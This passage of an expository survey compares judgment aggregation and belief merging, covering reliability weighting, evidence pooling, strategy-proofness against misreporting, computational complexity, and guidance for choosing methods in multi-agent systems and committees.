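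They also ran simulations with ten atoms, which gives 1,024 possible states. At low noise, about 30 sources were enough to identify the true state exactly more than 90% of the time. They tested each operator only on the noise it was meant for, so the figures do not show how much accuracy a group loses by choosing the wrong operator.

In their framework no source ever reports a state that violates μ. That suits judges who know the law, but it breaks the derivation of minisum. Suppose each judge errs independently on obligation, action and liability, with probability 0.3 each, and starts again whenever the answers violate the law. If five of nine judges end up with 100 and four with 111, minisum selects 100, because its total distance from the votes is 8, against 10 for 111. Yet these votes are about 1.3 times as probable if 111 is true as if 100 is. If 100 were true, we would expect about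 a quarter of the judges to report 000, which differs from it in only one atom, and none did. Every other lawful state differs from 111 in at least two atoms, so judges are more likely to report the true state when it is 111.

The derivation still holds if sources can report impossible states and the group applies the constraint μ only to the result. Sensors without access to each other's readings usually work this way, which is why the uncorrected readings gave the better answer about the water pipe.

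### Sources of unequal or unknown reliability

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, research on merging generally assumes that the sources are equally reliable, though some researchers have added weights or priorities. The derivation of minisum shows what the weights should be. If source i errs on each atom with its own probability eᵢ, the most likely state minimises the sum of distances after multiplying each by

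wᵢ = log((1 − eᵢ) / eᵢ)

With natural logarithms, a source that errs 10% of the time has weight 2.20, and one that errs 30% of the time has weight 0.85. The more reliable source therefore outweighs two of the less reliable ones but not three. A source that is right half the time has weight 0, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, because the opposite of what it reports is more likely to be true.

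Often nobody knows the sources' error rates. Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, argues that giving all sources equal weight in this case is right for preferences but wrong for beliefs. Members of a group may be entitled to an equal say in what it wants, but one expert may still be more accurate than another.

His example has two sources that rate three scenarios from 0 (most likely) to 3 (least likely). The sources could be doctors and the scenarios diagnoses.

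| Diagnosis | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Equal weights | Doctor 1 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | **2** | **3** |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Suppose that B calls for antibiotics and C does not. A hospital that knows nothing about the doctors, and so weights them equally, gives antibiotics. A hospital that knows doctor 1 is twice as reliable is undecided between B and C. Liberatore objects that the hospital with less information reaches the firmer conclusion. That alone is not decisive, because people often become less sure as they learn more. The better objection is that weighting the doctors equally means assuming they are equally reliable, which nobody has checked.

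Liberatore proposes that the group consider every possible set of positive weights and accept only what holds under all of them. In the example, A wins if doctor 2 is much more reliable, C wins if doctor 1 is, and B wins if they are equal, so the hospital keeps all three diagnoses open. The method still excludes a state if another state is closer to at least one source and no further from any, because the first state then loses under all weights.

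With the drastic distance, this procedure gives the same result as the maximal consistent subsets of Baral and colleagues. If the experts' reliability is entirely unknown, their method is correct to leave the vaccine question open, because the one dissenter's judgment may deserve more weight than the other three combined. In that case, its failure to count how many experts hold each view is not the defect it seemed to be.

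Liberatore also considers the case where one source is completely right but nobody knows which. If a cardiologist, a lung specialist and an allergist disagree about a patient, the one whose field covers the illness is probably right about everything. The group should then keep only states that fit at least one specialist's opinion. This is a truth-based reason for disjunctive merging, in addition to the concern about mixing two treatments.

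The drawback is that the hospital may be unable to decide. Even if a hundred more experts endorsed the vaccine, the question would still be open, because the dissenter's weight has no upper limit. But a group rarely knows nothing about how reliable its experts are relative to one another. If the hospital knows only that no expert is more than twice as reliable as another, the three supporters together outweigh the dissenter, and it can accept that the vaccine works.

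### Merging the evidence instead of the judgments

Jon Williamson's proposal, mentioned earlier with the three guards, is to merge evidence instead of judgments. In a later paper, he defends a version in which the group uses the merged evidence to form degrees of belief, then chooses its judgment by expected utility.

The argument for pooling evidence rather than judgments is strongest when members hold different evidence. Suppose one machine in ten has a hidden fault, and three engineers each run a different test. A warning is four times as likely on a faulty machine as on a sound one, the tests err independently, and all three give a warning. Each engineer knows only one result, so each puts the probability of a fault at 4/13, or 0.31, and judges the machine sound. Any rule that adopts unanimous judgments would therefore declare it sound, although the three warnings together make the probability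 of a fault 64/73, or 0.88.

Pooling evidence also prevents double counting. If three judges each believe the same witness, who is right 70% of the time, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the witness's testimony alone. Assuming that both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the judges are right is 0.7, but a group that treated them as independent judges with an accuracy of 0.7 would put it at 0.93.

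Decision theory separates what the group believes from what it should do. If running a faulty machine costs twenty times as much as stopping a sound one, the engineers should stop it whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1/21, or about 0.05. A single warning justifies stopping the machine, but the engineer who saw it would still answer no to "is the machine faulty?", so yes/no judgments discard the information the group needs for this decision.

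Pieces of evidence can conflict too, which makes merging them a problem. Williamson (2015), in *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence*, accepts that the approach requires a procedure for merging evidence and therefore an account of what evidence is. He argues that the standard merging axioms need some alteration to work for evidence. The proposal therefore still requires merging, but at an earlier stage.

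A practical objection is that the evidence may be unavailable. *The Joint Aggregation of Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* points out that groups often know only what their members believe, not how confident they are. A database may record an allergy without recording who diagnosed it or how, and an experienced doctor may be unable to explain what made a patient look ill. People with the same evidence can also disagree about how probable it makes something, or about how bad each kind of error would be, and the group must then aggregate their probabilities or utilities. In a court, the law may also require the verdict to come from the judges' own votes.

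A group that has only its members' judgments can still treat them as evidence. Hartmann and colleagues compare the voting rules with an outside decision-maker, such as a mayor with an advisory board, who starts with a probability for the conclusion and updates it on the members' votes. Updating is the best possible method if the mayor knows how accurate the members are, but with eleven members the premise-based rule does almost as well. Overestimating the members' accuracy does little harm, because the mayor then follows their majorities on the premises. Underestimating it can lead to bad decisions, because the mayor then falls back on the initial opinion and ignores good advice.

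## Strategic reporting and the cost of computing the result

Jury theorems assume that all members report what they believe. But a member who cares about the outcome may get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their beliefs, and some methods make this much easier than others. Methods also differ in how much computation they need, which can rule out an otherwise attractive method when there are many issues.

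### Lying about a premise

Under the premise-based rule, judge 2 in the contract case could clear the defendant by falsely denying the obligation. Judge 3, who also thinks the defendant is not liable, could do the same by falsely denying the act.

The lie helps a judge 3 who cares about the verdict, but not one who wants the court's whole record to be as close as possible to their own opinion, 010. Both results differ from 010 on two issues. The result of honest reporting, 111, differs on the obligation and the verdict, and the result after the lie, 100, differs on the obligation and the action.

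Dietrich and List define manipulation one issue at a time. A member can manipulate an issue if a false report moves the group's answer on it towards the member's sincere answer, so judge 3's lie counts. Their Theorem 2 says that a rule that accepts every profile and that nobody can manipulate must satisfy both independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Independence blocks lies about other issues, like judge 3's, and reinforcement monotonicity helps to block lies about the issue itself. For example, the three economic experts' average estimate of productivity was €103,000 per worker. By reporting €155,000, expert 1 can raise the average to €116,000, which is expert 1's honest estimate. The median is €106,000, and expert 1 cannot raise it because their honest estimate is already above it.

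By Theorem 3, if the links between issues fail the safe-agenda test, any rule that accepts every profile, always gives a consistent result, treats members alike and satisfies pairwise neutrality can be manipulated. For example, the premise-based repair of the economic forecasts, which gave a GDP of €2,756 billion, can be manipulated. Expert 1 believes that employment will be 25 million and GDP €2,900 billion. If expert 1 instead reports employment of 27.4 million, that becomes the median, and the panel's GDP rises to about €2,904 billion.

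A group can avoid manipulation by giving up one of the conditions. The court's strict quota rule, which answers yes only if all three judges do, is consistent and nobody can manipulate it, but it favours "no" so heavily that it violates pairwise neutrality. Dietrich and List note that members don't always use an opportunity to manipulate, because they need to know roughly how the others will vote and some care about being truthful.

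### What a source can gain by lying to a merging operator

In belief merging it is less obvious what a successful lie is, because a source submits a base and gets back a set of possible states. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, use three measures of how satisfied a source is:

- *Weak*: the source is satisfied if the result leaves at least one model of its base possible.
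- *Strong*: the source is satisfied only if the result entails its base.
- *Probabilistic*: satisfaction is the share of the result's models that are also models of the source's base.

An operator is *strategy-proof* for a measure if no source can raise its own satisfaction by submitting a false base.

In their main example, three friends plan a holiday. The atoms stand, in order, for a long holiday, the seaside and the mountains. Marie would accept staying at home (000), a short trip to the mountains (001) or a long holiday that includes both places (111). Alain would accept the short mountain trip or a long seaside holiday (110), and Pierre would accept staying at home or the long seaside holiday. They merge their wishes with minisum, and Marie lies by leaving out 111.

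| Holiday | Marie, honest | Marie, lying | Alain | Pierre | Sum, honest | Sum, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home (000) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| Short, mountains (001) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| Long, seaside (110) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| Long, both places (111) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The other four states score at least 3 either way. With honest reports, three holidays tie, including the long seaside holiday, which Marie does not want. It scores well partly because it is one step from 111, which she does want. When she leaves 111 out of her report, the seaside holiday drops out of the tie and both remaining options suit her. Her probabilistic satisfaction rises from 2/3 to 1, and she is now satisfied under the strong measure too.

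With the drastic distance, the same lie has no effect. Only the number of people who accept each holiday matters, and two people accept each of the first three whether or not Marie mentions the fourth. Leaving out a state you accept can only count against that state, and adding one you reject can only count in its favor. Everaere and colleagues prove that operators based on the drastic distance are strategy-proof for all three measures.

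| Operator | Weak measure | Strong measure | Probabilistic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance with any function f | always | always | always |
| Sum of Hamming distances | if the source's true base has one model, or there are two sources and no constraint | same as for the weak measure | if the source's true base has one model |
| Gmax with Hamming distance | no | only with two sources, no constraint and a true base with one model | no |
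| Maximal consistent subsets | always | always | no |

Under the sum, a source with a single model cannot improve the position of its true state by lying. If it submits a base that is k steps from its true state, the total for that state rises by k, and the total for any other state rises by at most k. But this protection assumes that the source wants its whole state in the result. In the court, minisum leaves 111, 100 and 010 tied, and judge 3, whose true opinion is 010, can make 100 the only result by reporting 000. This removes judge 3's own opinion from the result but guarantees the verdict that judge 3 wants.

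Arbitration operators are more open to manipulation because they select states as close as possible to every source, so a source can gain by exaggerating, as it can when reports are averaged. Suppose one financial expert expects the first two of four shares to rise (1100) and another expects all four to fall (0000). Gmax selects 1000 and 0100, so the group expects one share to rise. If the first expert claims that all four will rise, Gmax selects the six states in which exactly two do. These include 1100, so the first expert is now satisfied by the weak measure. The sum already selects 1100 when the first expert reports honestly, and the exaggeration would only add other states.

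Everaere and colleagues also find that satisfying the IC postulates neither guarantees nor prevents strategy-proofness. Both sums in the table satisfy all nine postulates, but only the one that uses the drastic distance is strategy-proof in general.

### What resistance to lying costs

The drastic distance ignores near-agreement, which can itself give members a reason to lie. Suppose one councillor wants three projects (111), another wants none (000), and the town can afford two. With the drastic distance, the town builds nothing, because no affordable result exactly matches the first councillor's wish. If that councillor claims to want only the first two projects, 110 ties with 000. By all three measures, the councillor is unsatisfied either way, but may well prefer the tie.

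Everaere and colleagues therefore test a fourth measure, based on the Hamming distance between the source's base and the result. Under this measure, neither the sum nor Gmax is strategy-proof with either distance, even when there are only two sources with one model each. So the drastic distance protects a group against strategic reporting when its members treat a near miss as a failure, which is more plausible for beliefs than for wishes.

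A group can also restrict what its members may report. Everaere and colleagues prove that, under every distance-based operator, a source never gains by the first three measures from *dilation*, submitting a weaker base than its true one. The source's own models already have distance 0, so a weaker base can only bring other states closer. Marie's lie worked because she falsely claimed that she would not accept 111. If members have to support each formula in their bases with evidence, they may be able to lie only by withholding beliefs, and they would not gain from that under these operators.

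### Who has a reason to lie

Manipulation is a concern only if the sources have preferences about the result. Everaere and colleagues note that databases normally have none. A faulty sensor gives wrong readings, but it does not adjust them to what the other sensors report. For such sources, a designer can choose the Hamming distance for its accuracy and ignore manipulation.

Committee members often care about the result, and so may software agents that pursue goals for different owners. Everaere and colleagues expect misreporting to be a worse problem with sophisticated artificial agents than with people, because the agents can better calculate which lie will work. An agent may also misreport because it wants to learn the truth while keeping it from its competitors.

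A designer should also ask who supplies a source's data. If the source is a database of product ratings, for example, the sellers who write some of the ratings have an interest in the result.

### Searching for the closest result

Issue-by-issue and premise-based voting need at most one count per issue. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) show that both take *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the premise-based rule, they assume that the premises are the atomic propositions.

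Distance-based methods have to compare whole combinations of answers, and there can be up to 2ⁿ interpretations of n atoms or 2ⁿ judgment sets on n issues. A computer that checks a billion of them per second would need about a second for n = 30 and more than 36 years for n = 60. The difficulty comes from the links between issues. Without them, minisum on complete opinions follows the majority on each issue.

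Better algorithms do not check every combination, but probably none is fast in all cases. The theory behind this uses the class *NP*, the yes/no questions whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as whether a formula has a model. Nobody knows a method that answers all such questions quickly, and most researchers believe there is none.

Suppose 100 members judge 20 issues, so the total distance of any result is between 0 and 2,000. It is an NP question whether some admissible result has a total of at most 1,000. The answer halves the range, and ten more such questions find the smallest total. One further question determines whether any of the closest results accepts a particular issue. The class Θ₂ᵖ consists of the problems that a computer can solve quickly given the answers to a number of NP questions that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Endriss and colleagues prove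 that minisum is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class.

*Complexity of the Winner Determination Problem in Judgment Aggregation*, by Endriss and de Haan, classifies the complexity of determining the outcome under several other rules. *DA2 merging operators*, by Konieczny, Lang and Marquis (2004), gives the result for merging.

| Task | Class | What a fast computer would also need |
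|---|---|---|
| Quota and premise-based rules | P | nothing |
| Minisum on judgment sets | Θ₂ᵖ | a few NP answers |
| Reversing as few majority answers as possible (Slater) | Θ₂ᵖ | a few NP answers |
| Removing as few members as possible until the majority is consistent (Young) | Θ₂ᵖ | a few NP answers |
| Accepting answers in order of support and skipping contradictions (Tideman), with a fixed tie-break | Δ₂ᵖ | many NP answers |
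| The same rule without a fixed tie-break | Σ₂ᵖ | a correct guess and many NP answers |
| Finding out whether a merged base entails a formula | at most Δ₂ᵖ | many NP answers |

The result for merging holds for any operator in a large family, as long as the distance and the functions that combine the distances are quick to compute. Konieczny and colleagues call this the "first level" of a hierarchy of difficulty, while papers on judgment aggregation use "second level" for the same classes, but the difference is only in terminology. Distance-based methods are about equally hard to compute in both theories, so computational difficulty is a reason to prefer simple voting to distance-based methods, but not to prefer judgment aggregation to belief merging.

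These are worst-case results, and many real problems are easier. Endriss and colleagues show how to write minisum as an integer program, a standard form that existing software can solve. For the court, let x, y and z be 1 or 0 for the answers on obligation, action and liability. The law becomes the inequalities z ≤ x, z ≤ y and x + y ≤ z + 1. The program then looks for the smallest value of

|3x − 2| + |3y − 2| + |3z − 1|

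where 3 is the number of judges, and 2, 2 and 1 are the yes votes on the three issues. The results 111, 100 and 010 each give 4, and 000 gives 5, the same totals as before.

Majority voting can also require difficult computation. It is reliable only on a safe agenda, and Endriss and colleagues find that testing an agenda for safety is typically even harder than computing minisum. A court that always uses the same three issues needs the test only once, but a system that generates a new agenda for every decision would have to repeat it each time.

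### Does the difficulty deter liars?

Members may not bother to look for a useful lie if it is hard to find. Endriss and colleagues prove that deciding whether a member can manipulate the premise-based rule is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP, although the rule is easy to compute. In their proof, one member has the deciding vote on many premises and wants a complicated conclusion to come out true. Finding which false votes to cast then amounts to finding truth values that make a formula true.

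Minisum (the Kemeny procedure) is harder to manipulate. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan, 2016) covers three ways of influencing it: a member lies, an outsider bribes some members and dictates their reports, or someone adds or removes issues. For each, deciding whether it can succeed is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and even checking whether a given lie would work can require solving an NP-complete problem.

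De Haan warns that these are also worst-case results, so manipulation may be easy in restricted settings. Judge 3, for example, could find a useful lie without a computer. The protection is weakest in small groups with few issues, where members often know one another's views. In large problems, where useful lies are hard to find, the group's result is also hard to compute, even when everyone reports honestly. Complexity is therefore a poor substitute for a rule that doesn't reward lying.

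### Adopting the most representative member

A group that finds minisum too slow to compute can limit the search to the judgment sets its members submitted. The *average-voter rule* picks the submitted set with the smallest total distance to all the others, and the *majority-voter rule* picks the one closest to the issue-by-issue majority. Endriss and Grandi show in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter* that the work for both rules grows roughly in proportion to the number of members times the number of issues.

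In their opening example, 41 people vote on three issues, which we can read as projects. Twenty vote 011, ten vote 101 and eleven vote 110. The majority accepts all three projects, at a total distance of 41 from the ballots, while the average-voter rule returns 011, at a distance of 42. If the budget covers only two projects, minisum would also choose 011.

The average-voter result's total distance from the members is always less than twice the minisum result's, unless both are zero. Let k be the distance from the minisum result to the nearest submitted set. Every member is at least k away from the minisum result, and switching to that submitted set adds at most k to each member's distance, so no one's distance more than doubles. The member who submitted the set ends up at distance 0, so the total less than doubles. If k is 0, the minisum result is itself a submitted set and the two rules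 give the same total. Endriss and Grandi show that no rule that always adopts a member's judgment set can guarantee a factor smaller than two.

The majority-voter rule has the same guarantee and is slightly faster, but it can choose odd representatives. In another of their examples, 23 people vote on five issues. Ten vote 01100, ten vote 00011, two vote 10000 and one votes 01111. The majority rejects every issue, and 10000 is the closest submitted set to that result, so the rule selects a set that only two people submitted, with a total distance of 65. Under the average-voter rule, 01100 and 00011 tie at 48, close to the minimum of 46.

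Both rules lift every constraint, but they violate independence, so they do not prevent lying. They also suit complete judgment sets much better than belief bases. If the hospital adopted the records of its most representative unit, it would lose the conclusion that the patient needs blood tests.

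## Tests for choosing a method, with cases from multi-agent systems

Researchers who compare judgment aggregation with belief merging mostly explain how the two differ, and a few say which problems suit each. The seven tests below turn those differences into steps for a designer, in an order we chose ourselves.

| Test | What the answer favours |
|---|---|
| 1. Must the group answer a known list of questions? | Yes: a fixed agenda. No: merging |
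| 2. Can every member answer every question? | Yes: complete judgment sets. No: "undetermined" answers, or merging |
| 3. Could beliefs outside the list change the answers? | Yes: merge the belief bases, then read off the answers. No: collect only the answers |
| 4. Whom do the constraints bind? | The members too: correct or return inputs that violate them. Only the result: accept such inputs |
| 5. Is there a fact to find? | Yes: a rule that fits the way the sources err. No: a rule that the members find fair |
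| 6. Do the members have a stake in the result? | Yes: a rule that gives little reward for lying. No: a rule chosen for accuracy alone |
| 7. Must the result be a definite yes or no? | Yes: a rule without ties, or a tie-break fixed in advance. No: leave ties open |

Tests 1 to 3 come first because they determine what the group collects. A group that has collected only yes/no answers cannot recover the beliefs behind them, but it can apply a different rule to the same answers later.

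### Deciding what to collect

A hiring committee that judges candidates on their teaching and research knows its questions in advance, and so does a city council that votes on a bridge and has to give its reasons (another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Slavkovik recommends judgment aggregation for such groups, and belief merging for a group that wants to know what several sources hold true but has no particular questions to answer.

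Slavkovik makes an exception for groups that only have to choose one option from a list, and recommends that they vote, because writing a ranking as yes/no answers takes one issue for every pair of options. The exception doesn't apply when the options are combinations. Slavkovik's example is a banquet with three possible starters, two main courses and three desserts, which makes 18 menus. Comparing them in pairs would take 153 issues, while an agenda with one issue per dish needs only eight, plus a constraint that the menu has exactly one dish for each course. The caterer can rule out particular combinations by adding constraints.

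Eight yes/no answers cannot express a conditional wish, such as "the fish, but only after the soup". If many members have such wishes, the group should let them submit formulas.

A form can also fail to distinguish "no" from "no opinion". Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, discuss ballots on which voters mark the candidates they approve. A voter who leaves a candidate unmarked may oppose that candidate or may not care, and the count treats both cases alike. Adding "undetermined" as a possible answer solves this, but members still cannot report relevant information that answers none of the form's questions.

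It is hard to tell whether members' beliefs beyond their votes matter before anyone has collected them. A designer can check by collecting the members' full beliefs once, for a sample of past cases, and deriving the answers both by merging first and by voting first. If the answers rarely differ, collecting only votes is enough.

### Deciding how to combine it

Members can break a constraint without making a mistake, even when they answer a fixed list of questions. In one of Slavkovik's examples, a traveller uses online reviews to decide whether to visit Sicily in July. In a simplified version, the traveller will go if and only if the beaches are good and the hotels are affordable.

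| | Good beaches | Affordable hotels | Recommends a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Review 2 | no | no | yes |
| Review 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | yes |

The second reviewer recommends Sicily for its food, which is a good reason but not one of the traveller's. The majority result breaks the traveller's rule. Minisum produces a tie between going, with hotels judged affordable, and staying at home, with hotels judged expensive. The tie depends on the second reviewer's recommendation, which has nothing to do with beaches or hotels. If the traveller applies the rule to only the reviewers' answers about beaches and hotels, the result is to stay at home. Slavkovik argues that the traveller's conditions have to hold, whether or not other people would decide in the same way. This requires aggregation rules that accept inputs that are incomplete or break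 the traveller's rule, but return a result that obeys it. Slavkovik notes that several majority-preserving rules are easy to extend in this way.

The test about facts depends on what each issue means, which the formulas do not show. Slavkovik considers majority preservation and respect for unanimity sensible requirements for matters of taste but not essential for questions of fact.

When there is no fact to find, choosing a fair rule still leaves much undecided. Lackner and Skowron describe 100 voters who must elect a committee of three from five candidates. Sixty-six voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. We can treat each ballot as a complete opinion and the committee size as a constraint.

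| Committee | Distance for the 66 | Distance for the 33 | Distance for the one | Sum | Voters at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 4 | 4 | **136** | 34 |
| a, b, d | 2 | 2 | 4 | 202 | **1** |
| a, d, e | 4 | 2 | 2 | 332 | 66 |

Minisum elects a, b and c, so 34 voters get no one they approve of. Gmax elects d and any two of a, b and c. Lackner and Skowron call a, b and d the more proportional committee, since about two thirds of the voters get two thirds of the seats. But Gmax is not a proportional rule. If the groups had 97, two and one members, it would still elect d, because doing so leaves only one voter at distance 4. A group that wants proportional representation needs a rule designed for it, and Lackner and Skowron mention that researchers have begun developing proportional merging operators.

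Committee elections are a special case of both judgment aggregation and belief merging. So when the inputs are complete opinions on a fixed list, the choice of rule matters much more than the choice of theory.

The tests on facts and on stakes can favor different methods. For example, if sellers have written some of the product ratings in several databases, the Hamming distance makes better use of near-agreement between the databases, but the drastic distance gives the sellers less to gain from exaggeration. Before giving up accuracy, a designer should check whether the stake can be removed, for instance by using only ratings from verified buyers. If the result must be definite, the group should fix its tie-breaking rule before anyone reports, because someone who picks the rule after seeing a tie can choose among the tied results.

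### Agents that vote on a joint plan

When agents need to agree on a plan, the plan usually determines the questions they must answer, such as whether each step is possible and whether the steps will achieve the goal. Each agent can normally form a view on each, and the group needs definite answers before it can act. The tests therefore favour a fixed agenda, as they do for an expert panel that has to report on a set list of forecasts.

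Giving every agent an equal vote on every issue may still be wrong. For example, only robot 1 can settle whether it is willing and able to lift a crate. Slavkovik calls such an answer a *controlled judgment* and shows that mixing controlled and ordinary judgments can produce a contradiction. In the following version, three robots each answer only some of the questions.

| | Robot 1 can lift the crate | If it can, the plan works | The plan works |
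|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | yes | | no |
| Robot 2, the planner | | yes | no |
| Robot 3 | | | yes |
| Majority of the answers given | yes | yes | no |

Slavkovik considers it an open question how a group should aggregate such an agenda. One possibility is to treat the controlled answers as constraints and vote only on the rest. If robot 1 has the final say on the first question and the planner on the middle one, the plan works. The two "no" votes in the last column were guesses about something those two answers settle. If only robot 1's answer is controlled, minisum produces a tie between accepting the last two statements and rejecting both, and either choice overrides two answers. The designer therefore has to decide who has authority over which question before choosing a rule.

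Groups of language models also vote, and recent papers have tried to improve on a simple count. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) studies several models that answer the same multiple-choice questions, and assumes that their answers are independent given the correct answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does not make that assumption. Models with similar training, or models that read each other's messages, may converge on the same wrong answer by similar reasoning, which the paper calls "confabulation consensus". Its method groups redundant reasoning and then examines the points where the remaining lines of reasoning diverge. Suppose three of five agents repeat one faulty argument, and the other two reach the right answer by different routes. A majority vote picks the wrong answer by three to two, although two distinct arguments support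 the right answer and only one supports the wrong one.

Both papers treat each question separately, so the doctrinal paradox cannot arise in them, but it can when questions are linked. For example, agents that review software might have to say whether outsiders can reach a function, whether the function fails to check its input, and whether it is a security hole, which it is if and only if both are true. These questions are linked in the same way as those in the contract case. The premise-based rule removes the contradiction, but if most agents share a mistake about the input check, the verdict will be consistent and wrong. A designer has to deal with shared errors before counting votes, and with the links between questions when choosing the rule.

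### Agents with partial information

Sensors, databases and exploring robots often hold partial information that overlaps. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe, 2026) gives the example of a search for casualties in two locations. One agent believes that exactly one location has casualties, so its belief has the models 10 (only location 1) and 01 (only location 2). The questions are known, since the rescuers want an answer for each location. But the agent would have to answer "undetermined" to both, and its belief that exactly one location has casualties would be lost. If a second agent has searched location 1 and found nobody, its belief has the models 01 and 00. Only 01 fits both beliefs, so merging sends the rescuers to location 2. The tests on gaps and on outside beliefs therefore override the test about a known list of questions.

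Liu and colleagues study agents that repeatedly merge their beliefs in pairs while also collecting evidence. Each belief is a set of possible states. Two propositions give four states, and so 15 possible beliefs, because an agent cannot rule out every state. In each round, an agent that is still uncertain receives evidence with a fixed probability, the *evidence rate*. The evidence gives a truth value for each proposition, and each value is wrong with a fixed probability, the *error rate*. The agent rules out the states that conflict with the evidence, unless this would leave none. The agent then joins a pool with another fixed probability, the *fusion rate*. The computer pairs agents in the pool at random, and both members of a pair adopt their merged belief.

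The merging step depends on how similar the two beliefs are. Liu and colleagues measure similarity as the number of states the beliefs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the similarity is above a threshold γ, the agents keep only the shared states. Otherwise they keep every state in either belief. When γ = 0, the agents keep the shared states whenever there are any, as the sum with the drastic distance does for two sources and no constraint. A higher γ makes the agents more cautious, which Liu and colleagues call *imprecise* fusion.

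Imprecise fusion violates postulate IC2, which requires jointly consistent beliefs to be conjoined. For example, the two rescuers' beliefs share one state out of three, a similarity of 1/3, so with a threshold of γ = 1/3 they keep all three states and no longer know where to go. Similarly, the three guards lose their conclusion about Petra at γ = 1/2, because p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q share two states out of four.

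The benefit appears when agents keep merging and some of them are wrong. Suppose one agent is certain of a false state and meets another that still considers three states possible, including that one. With γ = 0, both become certain of the false state, and because agents stop collecting evidence once they are certain, neither is likely to discover the error. With γ = 1/3, both end up considering three states possible and go back to looking for evidence.

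Liu and colleagues first analysed a mathematical model of a very large population. They calculated which combinations of evidence rate and fusion rate make the true consensus the only stable one, meaning that the population does not drift away from it after a small disturbance.

| Error rate | Precise fusion (γ = 0) | Imprecise fusion (γ from 1/3 to just under 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 70% of combinations | the same |
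| 0.3 | about 30% | about 50% |

The absolute gain was largest at an error rate of about 0.28. In one run of the model, 97% of the population started out certain of the completely false state, with an error rate of 0.4 and the other two rates at 0.5. The population converged on the false state with γ = 0, reached the truth with γ = 1/3, and never agreed on anything with γ = 3/4.

Further simulations used groups of 100, 200 and 400 agents and error rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 50 runs per setting. Imprecise fusion again did better when most agents started out wrong, and its advantage grew with group size. When agents merged rarely and received evidence often, both kinds of fusion worked well. In the large-population model, imprecise fusion could do harm when most agents were right from the start, because it slowed their agreement.

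The study compares merging operators only with one another, not with voting on issues, so the case for merging in this setting still depends on the information that an agenda would lose. It also assumes that any two agents can meet and covers only two propositions. Three propositions would allow 255 possible beliefs, and four would allow 65,535.

The case for keeping IC2 depends on how often the group merges. A hospital that merges its units' records once before acting on them has reason to keep IC2 and draw every conclusion the records support, while robots that exchange beliefs hundreds of times with noisy sensors have reason to give it up. The result of pairwise merging can also depend on the order in which agents meet, a problem that merging all the bases at once avoids. For example, three agents might hold 11, 11 and 00, with γ = 0. If the agent with 00 meets one of the others first,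 their merged belief is {11, 00}, and merging that with the remaining 11 gives 11. If the two agents with 11 meet first, merging their shared belief with 00 gives {11, 00}.

### Agents that state goals as formulas

Sometimes the group has a fixed list of decisions to take, but its members' wishes don't fit into a list of yes/no answers. Novaro, Grandi and colleagues developed *goal-based voting* for this situation in *Goal-based Collective Decisions* (2018). Each agent submits its goal as a formula over the issues, much as in belief merging, and the group decides yes or no on each issue, much as in judgment aggregation.

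In *Strategic Majoritarian Voting with Propositional Goals*, Novaro and colleagues give the example of three people organising a workshop, who must decide whether to publish formal proceedings, whether to hold a poster session and whether to book a restaurant close by or in the suburbs. The first wants no proceedings, no posters and a restaurant in the suburbs. The second wants posters and a restaurant in the suburbs, and has no view on the proceedings. The third wants proceedings and, if there are posters, a restaurant close by. With the decisions in that order, and 1 standing for yes or for a restaurant close by, the models of their goals are 000 for the first, 010 and 110 for the second, and 100, 101 and 111 for the third.

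One of the rules, *TrueMaj*, gives each person one vote per issue and divides it equally among the models of that person's goal. The second organiser's vote on the proceedings therefore splits evenly. The third organiser gives the posters one third of a vote, because one of the three models of that organiser's goal includes them.

| Issue | Organiser 1 | Organiser 2 | Organiser 3 | Total for yes, out of 3 | Result |
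|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | tie |
| Posters | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 | no |
| Restaurant close by | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 | no |

Minisum merging gives the same answer here, because 000 and 100 tie with a total distance of 2. But merging may in general leave many more outcomes tied, and Novaro and colleagues rule it out for that reason. If all three organisers wanted at least one of proceedings and posters, merging would leave three plans open. TrueMaj would choose both, since each appears in two of the three models. TrueMaj can still tie, as it did on the proceedings above, but only on an issue where the votes are exactly equal. Novaro and colleagues also prove that a set of axioms characterises TrueMaj, much as similar axioms characterise majority voting in judgment aggregation.

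A group that decides issue by issue may miss a goal that all its members share. Novaro and colleagues give the example of visiting exactly one of three places in Stockholm, a goal whose models are 100, 010 and 001. If every member has this goal, each member's vote gives one third to each place, so TrueMaj rejects all three and the group goes nowhere. IC2 requires any IC merging operator to return the three one-place trips, and any tie-break between them would satisfy everybody. Merging followed by a tie-break is therefore the safer choice when the goals link the issues closely. Goal-based majority voting suits groups whose members mostly care about each issue for its own sake and leave some issues open.

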